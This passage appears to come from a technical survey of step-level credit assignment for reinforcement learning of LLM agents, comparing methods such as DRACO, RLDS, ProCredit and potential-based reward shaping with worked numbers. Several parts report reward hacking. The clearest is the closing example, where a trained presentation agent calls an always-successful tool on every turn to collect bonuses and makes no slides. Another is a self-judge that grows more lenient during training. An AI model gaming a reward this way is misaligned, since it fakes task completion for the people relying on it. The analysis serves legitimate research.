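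Steps 1 and 2 get top marks from a single verdict about a criterion that covers almost the whole rollout. Evidence this thin was normal in Gandhi and colleagues' training run, where the median step had one citation and the mean was 1.95, so most cited steps had a quality of exactly 0 or 1.

With so few verdicts, a single criterion can greatly change how credit is divided among the steps. If the broad criterion were removed and the rollout's advantage stayed the same, step 5 would get 57% of the total push instead of 12%, and steps 3, 4 and 6 would get nothing. This could easily have happened, because DRACO drops every criterion that no rollout in the group failed. It kept the broad criterion only because at least one of the other five rollouts failed it.

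The judge didn't cite step 7, so the step was given the average quality of the cited steps, 0.61. An uncited step always gets an equal share of the total push (here one-seventh), because its weight is the average of the others. That is a sensible neutral value, but it can dilute the method's effect. If the judge cites five steps of a fifteen-step rollout, the ten uncited steps split two-thirds of the push equally.

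### When the verdicts don't separate the steps

The rule can distinguish between steps only if the rollout has both passes and fails. If a rollout with a positive advantage has only passes, or one with a negative advantage has only fails, every step gets the same weight and an equal share of the total credit, so the judge's verdicts no longer affect the division. This differs slightly from GRPO, which gives every token the same advantage rather than every step the same total.

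The weights are all zero if a rollout with a positive advantage has only fails, or one with a negative advantage has only passes. The formula would then divide by zero, so the training code uses GRPO's uniform advantage instead. It does the same when the judge cites no steps.

Gandhi and colleagues counted how often the verdicts gave no basis for dividing credit among steps, either because they were unanimous or because no criterion survived. With their fixed rubric, this was true of 23.6% of rollouts in the first ten training steps and 91.9% in the last 25. With DRACO's changing rubrics, the share rose from 29.7% to 56.5%. When a model passes nearly every fixed criterion, there are few failures to trace to a step, so the citation rule needs criteria that the current model still fails. Even with changing rubrics, the rule had no effect on the division of credit in about half of the rollouts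 across training.

### What is lost by never changing the sign

Zeros like those for A's wrong email and C's correct search may be common. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge mark every step in 1,000 solutions to math problems. The judge marked 18.2% of the steps as wrong in solutions with correct answers, and 49.9% as right in solutions with wrong answers.

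Together, these mismatched steps make up 38% of the steps in the sample. Suppose correct answers get positive advantages and wrong answers get negative ones. GRPO would then push all of the mismatched steps in the wrong direction. DRACO's rule, with a perfect judge marking each one, would prevent that, but these steps would provide no direct training signal. The proportion could be quite different for agents, whose steps include actions and tool results as well as reasoning.

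Setting a doubtful step's advantage to zero can be useful in itself. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this without a judge. It measures the model's confidence in each reasoning step as the average log-probability of the step's tokens. It then sets the advantage to zero for the least confident 30% of steps in correct solutions and the most confident 30% in failed ones.

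One reason to spare steps in a failed solution is that the failure may be unrelated to the reasoning. When Wang and colleagues cut off 8,000-token solutions at 4,000 tokens, about 29% of the correct ones became failures, mostly because the cut removed the final answer or the closing steps. Spared steps get zero credit and the other steps in a failed solution get negative credit, so training shifts the model away from only the latter. Unlike DRACO, this method discards the credit it removes. Applied to A, it would give the email 0 and leave the search and booking at +0.45.

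Xie and colleagues allow the sign of a step's advantage to change. Their judge ties each criterion to one reasoning step. When a criterion is met, the step gains points if the criterion describes good practice and loses points if it describes a known error. They compare each step's points with those of the same-numbered step in other solutions to the problem, using the mean and standard deviation as GRPO does, and add the resulting offset to the solution's ordinary advantage.

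In the flight group, suppose each correct step earns one point. Only B's email is correct, so the emails have a mean of 1/4 and a standard deviation of 0.433, and A's wrong email gets an offset of −0.58. Adding this to A's advantage of +0.45 gives −0.13, a small penalty. C's correct search gets an offset of +0.58, which turns its −0.45 into +0.13. (Xie and colleagues base the ordinary advantage mainly on whether the answer is correct. The fraction of criteria passed replaces it here to allow a comparison with DRACO.)

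This recovers the lost signal, but a wrong verdict on a step can now reverse the sign of its credit, and a rollout's total credit is no longer fixed. The offsets also need careful normalisation. When Xie and colleagues left out the comparison across solutions, average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.8%, because points that every solution earned dominated the update and the model began to write its solutions as a single step. Comparing steps at the same position suits mathematics better than agents. The average solution on their benchmarks had between 1.6 and 3.6 steps, so the second step of one solution may well resemble the second step of another, whereas the seventh step might be a search in one agent rollout and an email in another.

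*AgentEvolver* (2025) applies signed step credit to agents. A language model labels every step good (+1) or bad (−1), and the training code standardises these labels and adds them to a separately standardised outcome reward. A bad step in a successful rollout can therefore have a negative advantage. But the labelling prompt partly restores the link between a step's credit and the rollout's outcome, because a step in a failed rollout counts as good only if it corrected or mitigated an error. If C counts as a failure, its correct search would be labelled bad, whereas DRACO would at least not penalise it.

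Gandhi and colleagues did not test a version of DRACO that can change the sign, so it is unclear whether the extra safety makes up for the lost signal. The case for safety is stronger when a step's quality depends on one verdict, as it usually does in their runs.

### The judge's cost, and letting the agent judge itself

DRACO makes about 20 calls to the judge for each group of six rollouts. Six calls score the rollouts, six cite steps, and the rest build the rubric. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the calls cost $1,607 over 100 training steps, or about $1 per group.

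An agent that cites its own steps would not need an outside judge. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for agents that search for information. When the record of a rollout becomes too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and cites the earlier steps that held critical evidence. Training multiplies the advantages of cited steps by positive weights, so here too the sign stays the same. Uncited steps keep their ordinary advantage. Most of the weights increase the size of an advantage and none reduces it, so the total size of the advantages is not fixed.

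These citations identify important steps but not whether they helped or hurt, so the correctness of the final answer has to determine whether a cited step gains or loses credit. Yin and colleagues also warn that a model could cite every step, which would make the citations useless for distinguishing steps. They guard against this by comparing rollouts. Two searches match if they retrieve largely the same documents. A cited search in a successful rollout gets the largest boost if at least two successful rollouts cite a matching search and no failed one does. If both successful and failed rollouts cite matching searches, it gets no boost.

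Gandhi and colleagues went further and had the 27-billion-parameter model they were training do all of the judge's work. To counter leniency, they let it reason before answering and had it score each rollout three times, counting a criterion as passed only if it passed all three times. Self-judging cut the judge's cost for 100 training steps to $316, about a fifth of what it had been. They priced the model's tokens at about 9 to 17 times less than GPT-5.4's, so the self-judge must have used considerably more tokens.

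Where its verdicts differed from GPT-5.4's, it was usually the more lenient judge. It passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. It also became more lenient as training went on, with wrong passes rising from 22.1% in the first quarter to 34.9% in the last. (Here "wrong" means different from GPT-5.4, which can itself be mistaken.)

These figures come from a simpler version that scored each rollout once, without reasoning first. If the errors in three scores were independent, requiring all three to pass would cut the 30.4% to about 3%. The improvement is probably smaller, because a model scoring the same rollout three times is likely to repeat some of its mistakes. The comparison also didn't cover the calls that cite steps.

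Gandhi and colleagues consider leniency the less harmful kind of error because it tends to narrow the differences between rollouts rather than change their order. But it can still badly distort step credit. If the judge wrongly passes A's email, A's reward rises to 1 and its advantage to +0.96. All three of A's steps now have a quality of 1, so the email's advantage rises from 0 to +0.96, and training reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correct search.

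## Giving each component its own advantage

DRACO (Gandhi et al.) never reverses the sign of a rollout's advantage, so A's wrong email could lose its credit but could not be penalized. Another option is to compare the rollouts on each component separately, so that A can be above average at booking and below average at emailing.

The simplest version is *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. GRPO adds the rewards first and then normalises the total, which loses information. With two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO produces the same pair of advantages whether the rollouts' total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO makes the advantages twice as large in the second case.

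In the flight group, GDPO's separate advantages for A are +0.58 for the flight, +1.00 for the price and −0.58 for the email. GDPO adds these up, rescales the sum across the batch and applies it to every token, so the email's tokens still get A's positive total. This matters less for the rewards that Liu and colleagues tested, such as the format and correctness of a single response. An agent's components usually depend on particular steps, so each advantage also has to be assigned to the steps that affect its component.

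### From grades to token advantages

In Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks (RLDS), Terzolo and colleagues give each advantage such a place. RLDS uses a fixed list of $K$ subtasks for each kind of task, with weights $\varphi_k$ that add up to 1. For HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, the subtasks (with their weights) are planning the search (0.25), adapting it to the results (0.30), extracting the evidence (0.30) and basing the answer on that evidence (0.15).

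For each subtask, the model grades its own rollout from 1 to 5 and identifies the decisive step, called the pivot. In a successful rollout, the pivot is the earliest step where the agent's handling of the subtask was essential to the success. In a failed rollout, it is the earliest step where the subtask went wrong.

The environment supplies the total reward $R_i$, and the grades $g_{i,k}$ determine how RLDS divides it among the subtasks:

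$$r_{i,k} = R_i\,\frac{g_{i,k}-1}{\sum_j (g_{i,j}-1)}$$

Subtracting 1 means that a subtask with the lowest grade gets no share, unless every grade is 1, in which case the subtasks get equal shares. The shares always add up to $R_i$, so a model that grades itself generously can't raise its own reward. Terzolo and colleagues wanted this safeguard because the same model acts and grades.

Each subtask then gets its own baseline, the group's mean share $\bar r_k$, and its own advantage:

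$$A_{i,k} = r_{i,k} - \bar r_k$$

The last stage places these advantages on the tokens:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}+\varepsilon}\sum_{k}\varphi_k\,A_{i,k}\,m_{i,k}(t)$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$ is the standard deviation of the rollouts' weighted sums $\sum_k \varphi_k A_{i,k}$ across the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The kernel $m_{i,k}(t)$ is a Gaussian centred on the pivot with a standard deviation of one step. A neighbouring step gets 61% of the pivot's value, and a step two away gets 14%. RLDS scales the kernel to average 1 over the rollout's tokens, so the kernel redistributes a subtask's advantage among them without changing the total.

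With equal weights, a rollout's average token advantage is the same as in GRPO, apart from scale. The shares add up to $R_i$ and their means add up to the group's mean reward, so the subtask advantages add up to $R_i$ minus that mean. The decomposition with equal weights therefore affects training only by changing where credit goes within each rollout. Unequal weights also change how much each rollout counts.

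Weights are an unreliable way to set priorities, though. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward was much easier to earn than another, models often optimized the easier one regardless of the weights. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold worked better.

### The flight group with separate advantages

Suppose the environment's reward in the flight group is the fraction of criteria passed, and the model grades each pass 5 and each fail 1. Rollout A has a reward of 2/3 and grades of 5, 5 and 1, so its shares are 1/3, 1/3 and 0. The group's mean shares are 1/4 for the search, 1/6 for the booking and 1/12 for the email. Before weighting, the subtask advantages are:

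| Rollout | Search | Booking | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.08 | +0.17 | −0.08 |
| B | +0.08 | +0.17 | +0.25 |
| C | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| D | −0.25 | −0.17 | −0.08 |

A's email now has a negative advantage although A as a whole is above average, and C's search has a positive one although C is below average.

Separate baselines also recover a signal from tied groups, such as four rollouts that each meet two of the three criteria. If two fail on the email, one on the price and one on the flight, the two with bad emails get advantages of +0.08 for the search, +0.08 for the booking and −0.17 for the email. Each rollout's advantages add up to zero, so the update shifts credit between steps without favouring any rollout as a whole.

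The kernel determines how much of the penalty reaches the email's tokens. This example assumes equal weights and three steps of equal length, each the pivot for its own subtask. It also treats the group as the whole batch, which puts the results on GRPO's scale. If each subtask's advantage went entirely to its pivot, A's search, booking and email would get +0.67, +1.34 and −0.67. With the kernel that Terzolo and colleagues use, they get +0.70, +0.61 and +0.03. This kernel spreads part of the booking's positive advantage to the email, which cancels the penalty.

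This overlap shrinks when the pivots are further apart. If the same rollout had ten equal steps, with pivots at steps 2, 5 and 9, the email at step 9 would get −0.95. Steps 8 and 10 would get about 60% of that penalty, whatever the agent did in them.

Credit becomes concentrated in longer rollouts. With 30 equal steps, a pivot in the middle gets about 12 times its subtask's advantage, and steps more than three away get almost none. This is a problem when an agent does the same kind of work several times. If it searches well at step 4 and badly at step 15, RLDS has to give both searches one grade and one pivot, whereas DRACO's judge can cite several steps for each criterion.

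### Where the reward shares go wrong

Multiplying by $R_i$ limits the influence of the model's self-grading, but a rollout with zero reward then gets zero shares regardless of its grades. With the all-or-nothing reward, only B has nonzero shares, 1/3 for each subtask, so the mean for every subtask is 1/12. A's advantage is therefore −0.08 on all three subtasks, the same as D's, and RLDS penalises A's correct search just as GRPO would.

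FrozenLake, one of Terzolo and colleagues' tasks, has such a reward. The agent crosses a grid without falling into a hole and earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The grades of a failed attempt therefore never matter, but its pivots still do because they determine which steps receive the penalty. If the grader places the pivots on the move into the hole, the penalty goes to the right step even though the shares carry no information.

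Another weakness of dividing by the sum of the grades is that the same grade on one subtask can earn a different share depending on the grades of the others. Suppose the environment checks only the booking, and a group has two rollouts that both earn 1. One has grades of 5, 5 and 5, so each subtask gets 1/3. The other has a bad email and grades of 5, 5 and 1, so its shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The mean share for the search is 5/12. The rollout with the good email therefore gets an advantage of −0.08 for its search, and the one with the bad email gets +0.08, although both searches were graded 5.

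The flight group avoids this only because its reward is the fraction of criteria passed, which makes each pass worth 1/3. When the reward and the grades measure different things, a high grade on one subtask takes credit away from the others. The division also removes any overall difference in quality that the reward doesn't reflect. For example, at the same reward, grades of 2, 2 and 2 produce the same shares as 5, 5 and 5.

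If the reward were negative, the formula would give the best-graded subtask the largest penalty. Terzolo and colleagues' reward for simulated science experiments subtracts 0.1 when the agent writes out its reasoning in fewer than half of its turns. A rollout that otherwise scored zero could therefore receive a negative reward, unless the code sets a minimum of zero.

### Retries from the point of failure

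If every rollout in a group earns zero, all the shares are zero and the group provides no gradient. RLDS reduces this problem by retrying failed rollouts, using a procedure from *R³L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The model diagnoses what went wrong, names the step at which it should have acted differently and continues from there with its own advice in the prompt. Training omits the advice from the prompt, so the model has to learn the better action without it.

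A retry has the same opening steps as the original rollout, so comparing the two gives no information about those steps. Shi and colleagues exclude them from the update. They also multiply positive advantages by 3, so that a few successes can outweigh many failures.

Terzolo and colleagues keep the exclusion but drop the multiplication. They sample six rollouts per task, retry up to three of the worst failures and put them all in one group. But the exclusion can conflict with the kernel. If a retry's pivot for searching is in the shared opening, most of that subtask's advantage falls on excluded tokens and is lost.

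### Subtasks that follow the stages of a task

Separate advantages are only useful if the pivots are in different places. If all the subtasks have the same pivot, they also have the same kernel $m_i(t)$, and the formula reduces to

$$\hat A_{i,t} = m_i(t)\,\frac{\sum_k \varphi_k A_{i,k}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}+\varepsilon}$$

The rollout again has a single signed number, concentrated around one step. If the grader put all three of A's pivots on the booking, the email would get +0.37 instead of +0.03.

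Terzolo and colleagues found that when the subtasks were abstract skills such as reasoning, tool use and self-correction, the grader's pivots tended to fall on the same turn. An agent uses all of these skills when it makes an important decision, so the same turn can be decisive for each of them. They therefore recommend subtasks that follow the stages of a task, such as planning a search, adapting it, extracting evidence and answering.

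Their own lists don't always do this. Those for the science experiments include ordering actions correctly, tracking the state of objects and applying scientific principles. The average pivots for all three fell between turns 11 and 13. Averages can hide differences within individual rollouts, but with pivots this close, the kernels would overlap heavily.

Stages suit tasks with a predictable order. They fit less well when an agent returns to earlier stages, for example by editing code, testing it and editing it again. Writing the lists also took several attempts for each environment. Other methods try to learn which criteria relate to which steps, or use the model's own probabilities to work this out.

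### A discriminator that matches criteria to tokens

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model, the discriminator, that identifies which tokens a criterion depends on. The method applies to single responses to instructions with several constraints, such as a required opening or a forbidden word. The discriminator takes one criterion and one response and gives every token a relevance score between 0 and 1.

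The training data is 62,714 examples labeled by a stronger language model. The labels for a forbidden word mark where it appears, while those for a criterion that covers the whole answer, such as tone, mark every token. Some of the failing answers are good answers that a model changed as little as possible to break one criterion. Others come from prompts that left out a criterion.

During reinforcement learning, a token's reward for a criterion is its relevance if the response met the criterion and the negative of its relevance if it didn't. The method normalises these rewards over the tokens of the response, averages them across criteria and adds half of the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

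If rollout A were a single response and the discriminator were perfect, the search and the booking would each get +0.68 and the email would get −0.02. DRACO gives them almost the same values, although this method could also produce clearly negative values if the token rewards had a larger share.

The labels mark no tokens when a criterion requires something that is absent, which would matter for agents. If A's email failed because it left out the confirmation number, no tokens would be marked for that failure, and the email would get +0.21. The normalisation may make such cases worse, because it cancels relevance scores only if they are exactly equal. When the scores are all close to zero, dividing by their tiny standard deviation would magnify random differences between them.

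The main ablation replaced the discriminator's scores with other weights. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which a 4-billion-parameter model satisfied every constraint on three instruction-following benchmarks:

| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.4 | 33.0 | 61.8 |
| Equal | 83.0 | 33.0 | 74.3 |
| Discriminator with simpler labels | 85.0 | 31.0 | 75.1 |
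| Full discriminator | 85.2 | 34.7 | 76.8 |

Equal weights amount to outcome-only training here. The full discriminator improved on them by about 2 points, while random weights lowered scores by more than 12 points on two of the benchmarks. Misplaced credit can therefore hurt performance much more than well-placed credit helps. The simpler labels came from a prompt that asked for relevant passages without first asking whether the criterion applied to the whole answer or required something to be absent. Training on these labels did worse than equal weights on IFBench.

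The discriminator added 8.5% to the computing time. *Rubrics to Tokens* proposes a version that scores an agent's turns, but only as future work.

### Step scores that add up to the outcome

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions by searching. Its rubric model takes the question, the steps so far and the current action, then generates three criteria for that action and scores each from −1 to 1. The step's score is the mean of the three. The criteria might cover whether an early search looks up the right person, or whether the final answer is well supported and properly formatted.

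Writing and scoring are two outputs of one network, which trains alongside the agent. Both models first learn from examples: GPT-4o mini produced the rollouts, and GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria and scores. After that, ARCO needs no outside judge. The rubric model's loss is

$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R\Big)^2$$

plus a penalty for drifting from its initial writing style. Here $s_t$ is the score of step $t$, and $R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without the penalty, the model could write meaningless criteria that happened to lead to convenient scores.

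The loss fixes only the total of the scores, so for two searches and a correct answer, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 fit as well as 0, 0 and 1. Tian and colleagues compared random pairs of one correct and one wrong rollout. The final action scored higher in the correct rollout 82–87% of the time, but searches did so only 58–65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They suggest that the signal from the outcome weakens on its way back to earlier steps.

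ARCO's method of turning scores into advantages adds to this problem. An action's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones, minus the average of such sums for actions at the same position. For the first action, the sum covers the whole rollout. If the scores add up to the outcome as intended, this sum equals the outcome, and the first action gets the same credit as in outcome-only training. The step scores can change the credit only from the second action onwards.

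In the ablation, a 4-billion-parameter agent answered 42.8% of the HotpotQA questions exactly right with the full method. Accuracy fell to 41.6% when the rubric model wasn't given the earlier steps, 39.8% when it scored actions without writing criteria, and 38.0% when it used three fixed criteria for every step. The test had 500 questions, so withholding the earlier steps made a difference of six questions. But it also lowered accuracy in the other five combinations of model and dataset, so chance is a less likely explanation.

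A rubric model with 4 billion parameters did no better than one with 0.6 billion. More criteria didn't help either. When the model wrote nine per step, they covered only about three distinct themes.

### The same tokens with and without the rubric

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Experience Twice*, trace credit to tokens without a judge's citations or a trained discriminator. Their method, Online Rubric Self-Distillation (ORSD), checks how a rubric changes the model's own probabilities. It has four stages:

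1. The current model reads a task and eight of its own rollouts, without their rewards, and writes four alternative rubrics of five to eight criteria each.
2. A separate model, which training leaves unchanged, scores every rollout on every criterion.
3. ORSD keeps the rubric whose average scores rank the rollouts most like their rewards do.
4. The current model computes the probability of each token in the rollouts twice, with and without that rubric in its prompt.

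The advantage of token $\ell$ in rollout $i$ is then

$$A_i + \alpha\,\big(\log p^{\text{with}}_{i,\ell} - \log p^{\text{without}}_{i,\ell}\big)$$

where $A_i$ is the GRPO advantage and $\alpha$ is 0.01 by default. Training changes only the agent. If a rubric for the flight task tells the model to check the confirmation number before emailing, the tokens of an unchecked email should become less likely and lose some credit.

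The correction is small. A token that becomes twice as likely with the rubric gains only 0.007 in advantage. To turn an advantage of +0.45 negative, the rubric would have to make a token more than $10^{19}$ times less likely. ORSD can change an advantage's sign, but at the default setting it will usually do so only when the ordinary advantage is close to zero.

In *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026), the final answer to a question determines the sign of a token's advantage, and a rubric for each user changes only its size. The rubric is not allowed to change the sign because a learned rubric can be wrong, and fitting the model too closely to it could pass its errors on to the model.

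ORSD puts all the criteria in the prompt together, so the change in a token's probability doesn't show which criterion caused it. Wu and colleagues also point out that the change measures how the model responds to the rubric, not whether the token was right. Choosing the rubric by how well it matches the rewards doesn't fix this, because a rubric can rank whole rollouts well without helping to locate the mistake in any of them.

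They tested the parts of the method on WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has to buy a product that fits a description:

| Version | Success, 1.7B model | Success, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.4% | 66.2% |
| One rubric per task, written before training | 58.2% | 72.3% |
| One new rubric each time, no selection | 60.9% | 67.6% |
| Four new rubrics, random choice | 59.6% | 69.9% |
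| Four new rubrics, best match with rewards | 63.0% | 77.1% |

The two versions without selection by reward should perform equally well on average, since choosing at random from four independent rubrics is equivalent to writing just one. The differences between them, 1.3 and 2.3 points, therefore show roughly how much results vary by chance. By that standard, selection clearly helped the 4B model but may not have helped the 1.7B model much. Without selection, new rubrics did worse for the 4B model than rubrics from before training.

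## Crediting each step for the progress or evidence it adds

Most of the methods so far score a finished rollout and then work out which steps each component depended on. We can instead score the components before and after every step and credit the step with the change. If one criterion is met before the booking and two are met after it, the booking earns the reward for the second criterion. This requires a way to score unfinished work, but not citations or pivots.

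### Why the payments cancel

Rewards of this kind are a form of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to the outcome reward to make learning easier. The danger is that an agent learns to collect the intermediate rewards and neglects the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of shaping that avoids this. Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state of the task a number, called its potential. A step that changes the state from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

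$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Adding $F$ to the original rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever $\Phi$ is. (A policy is an agent's way of choosing actions.)

The reason is easiest to see with $\gamma = 1$. Over $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

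Every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). The theorem also requires the potential to be zero once the task has ended, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. All rollouts of a task start from the same state, so shaping adds the same constant to each one's total reward and can't change which is best.

In the flight task, let the potential be the fraction of the three criteria that currently hold. Suppose rollout A continues for a fourth step, in which the agent upgrades the seat and exceeds the budget:

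| Step | Progress before | Progress after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0 | 1/3 | +1/3 |
| Booking | 1/3 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| Wrong email | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Seat upgrade | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The upgrade gets a reward of −1/3, which offsets the +1/3 from the booking. If the agent then cancelled the upgrade, it would get +1/3 back, so breaking and repairing a criterion adds nothing to the total reward. A reward that counted gains but ignored losses would give the agent 1/3 for every such cycle. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that don't come from a potential.

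The wrong email earns 0, just as a harmless lookup would, because neither adds progress. The change in progress doesn't measure whether a step should have added any.

The table omits the final shaping reward, which subtracts the agent's remaining progress, here 1/3, to return the potential to zero at the end of the task. With this term included, the shaping rewards in every rollout add up to zero. GRPO uses only the total reward, so it would compute the same advantages as it does from the outcome reward alone. For shaping to help, a method must therefore either drop the final term or compute credit separately for each step.

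### Where the guarantee ends

According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, potential-based shaping and rescaling all the rewards are the only reward changes guaranteed not to make a worse policy optimal, unless one knows more about the task. Training methods for LLM agents often lack this guarantee because they keep the final progress as part of the score or add a fixed bonus for certain actions.

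Some also credit each step only with the change in progress it makes. The theorem concerns the total reward over a rollout, so it doesn't cover this either. A search that only reads data doesn't change the environment, so it would earn no credit even if the booking depended on it.

Normalising the step rewards within a group causes a similar problem. In the original flight group, half of the steps complete a criterion, so normalising turns their reward of 1/3 into +1 and the other steps' 0 into −1. This penalises a neutral step as much as it rewards completing a criterion. If training adds these values up over a rollout, they no longer telescope, and each additional neutral step lowers the total.

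Such a method may still work, but the theorem gives no guarantee for it, so the evidence has to come from experiments or a separate argument.

### Rerunning the final checks after every step

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, apply credit by difference to tasks that a program can grade. AppWorld already has tests for the final state of each task. During training, ProCredit reruns them after every step and defines the progress $\Phi_t$ as the fraction that pass. Only tests that fail at the start count, so progress begins at zero. (An agent that damages something that was right at the start therefore loses no progress, though it can still lose the outcome reward.)

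Step $t$ earns $r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$, where $c$ is 0.5. The score of the whole rollout is the outcome reward $R$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, plus all the step rewards:

$$S = R + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$$

ProCredit standardises these scores within the group, as GRPO does with outcome rewards, to get a trajectory-level advantage. It also computes the return from each step onwards, which leaves out the progress made before that step:

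$$G_t = R + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1})$$

The step-level advantage is $G_t$ minus the average of all such returns in the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the two terms.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a request to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off the two others, Gym and Work. Each of the three tests is worth 0.167. In attempt A, the agent reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. In attempt B, it fails to switch off the Work alarm, and in attempt C it makes all three changes. The scores are 0, 0.333 and 1.5, which give trajectory-level advantages of −0.776, −0.353 and +1.129.

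| Attempt and step | Step reward | Return from this step | Step-level advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: read the list | 0 | 0.333 | −0.333 | −0.686 |
| B: set alarm to 06:00 | +0.167 | 0.333 | −0.333 | −0.686 |
| B: switch off Gym | +0.167 | 0.167 | −0.500 | −0.853 |
| B: declare completion | 0 | 0 | −0.667 | −1.019 |
| C: read the list | 0 | 1.5 | +0.833 | +1.962 |
| C: set alarm to 06:00 | +0.167 | 1.5 | +0.833 | +1.962 |
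| C: switch off Gym | +0.167 | 1.333 | +0.667 | +1.795 |
| C: switch off Work | +0.167 | 1.167 | +0.500 | +1.629 |
| C: declare completion | 0 | 1.0 | +0.333 | +1.462 |

Both of A's steps get −1.443. B is penalized less than A, although both failed, and its largest penalty goes to the step where the agent declared the task complete instead of dealing with the Work alarm. Reading the list earns no reward of its own but gets the same credit as the step after it. That is appropriate if the lookup made the next step possible, but a pointless lookup in the same place would get the same credit.

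Within an attempt, a step's advantage exceeds that of the next step by exactly its own reward. On average, this difference doesn't change the direction of the update, even though it looks like a bonus for productive steps. Nothing the model writes at step $t$ can affect the progress made before it, so subtracting that progress works like subtracting a baseline and removes noise. Without the subtraction, training would credit the email in the flight task with progress that came from the search.

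ProCredit keeps the final progress in the score, which could change the aim of training. Ma and colleagues prove that every success outscores every failure. They also prove that the best policies are unchanged if some policy can complete the task with certainty, because such a policy maximises both the chance of success and the final progress.

The two aims can conflict if no policy can be sure of success. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time and makes no progress when it fails. Its expected score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Another succeeds 40% of the time and passes 90% of the tests when it fails. Its expected progress is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94, so its expected score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.87. Training would therefore favour the second policy, even though it succeeds less often.

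### What ProCredit gained, and from what

Ma and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 90 AppWorld tasks and tested them on 168 others. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, final progress added to the outcome | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
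| ProCredit, step rewards spread over tokens | 63.2 | 74.6 | 78.5 |
| ProCredit with a discount of 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

The methods in the second and third rows give each rollout the same score, but only ProCredit also uses the step-level term, which adds 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 points. On 417 harder tasks, some with apps that did not appear in training, the term adds 5.1, 1.7 and 3.1 points. Without it, adding progress to the rollout's score doesn't reliably beat using the outcome alone.

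The advantage over other outcome-only methods is less certain. With the 4B model, the strongest of them, *DAPO*, reached 67.5%. That is 4.1 points below ProCredit, but the standard deviation across DAPO's three runs was 5.6 points. With the 35B model, three other outcome-only methods came within a point of ProCredit on the ordinary test tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to larger models failing less often, which leaves less for progress scores to distinguish. Among groups with no success, 54.9% contained differences in progress for the 4B model and 38.6% for the 9B model.

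The fourth row is harder to explain. This version gradually removes a step's own reward from its credit over the step's tokens. The small change lowered the 4B model's score by 8.3 points but barely affected the 35B model's. Perhaps the later tokens of a productive step need the full reward, but with three runs per version, chance may account for part of the difference.

Discounting did more damage as models got larger. With a discount factor of 0.95, every extra step takes 5% off the value that earlier steps get from later rewards, even if the extra step was necessary. In groups where all the rollouts succeeded, the shortest had the highest average credit 92–94% of the time with discounting and 5–16% of the time without it. The 9B model learned to finish early. On the hardest tasks, it took 24 steps instead of 31, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

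In a second environment, ToolSandbox, ProCredit beat GRPO by 2.4 to 3.6 points. The test had only 21 tasks, so one task in a single run is worth about 4.8 points, more than any of these gains.

ProCredit depends on tests that can run on unfinished work and that pass at different times. If a task has only one test, or if all its tests pass at the last step, the step-level credit is the same throughout the rollout. This can happen in the flight task, because a test that looks up the booking can't confirm the right flight until the booking exists. The search then gets no credit, and the booking gets credit for both criteria at once.

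### Fixed payments for successful actions

In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) train a 7-billion-parameter model to make slide presentations with 14 tools. They score the slides on six components, including layout, content and how well another model can reconstruct the original request from the slides. A step earns the change in the weighted average of these scores, plus 0.01 if the tool call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. Finishing the presentation earns a further 0.1.

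The changes in quality add up to the final quality, but the bonuses don't come from a potential. This therefore isn't potential-based shaping, as Kumar and Arunachalam call it, and their conclusion that it preserves the optimal policy doesn't follow. One tool displays the current slides and always reports success. After 1,000 training steps, the model called that tool on all 35 of its turns and made no slides, collecting a bonus of 0.01 per call, or 0.35 in total.

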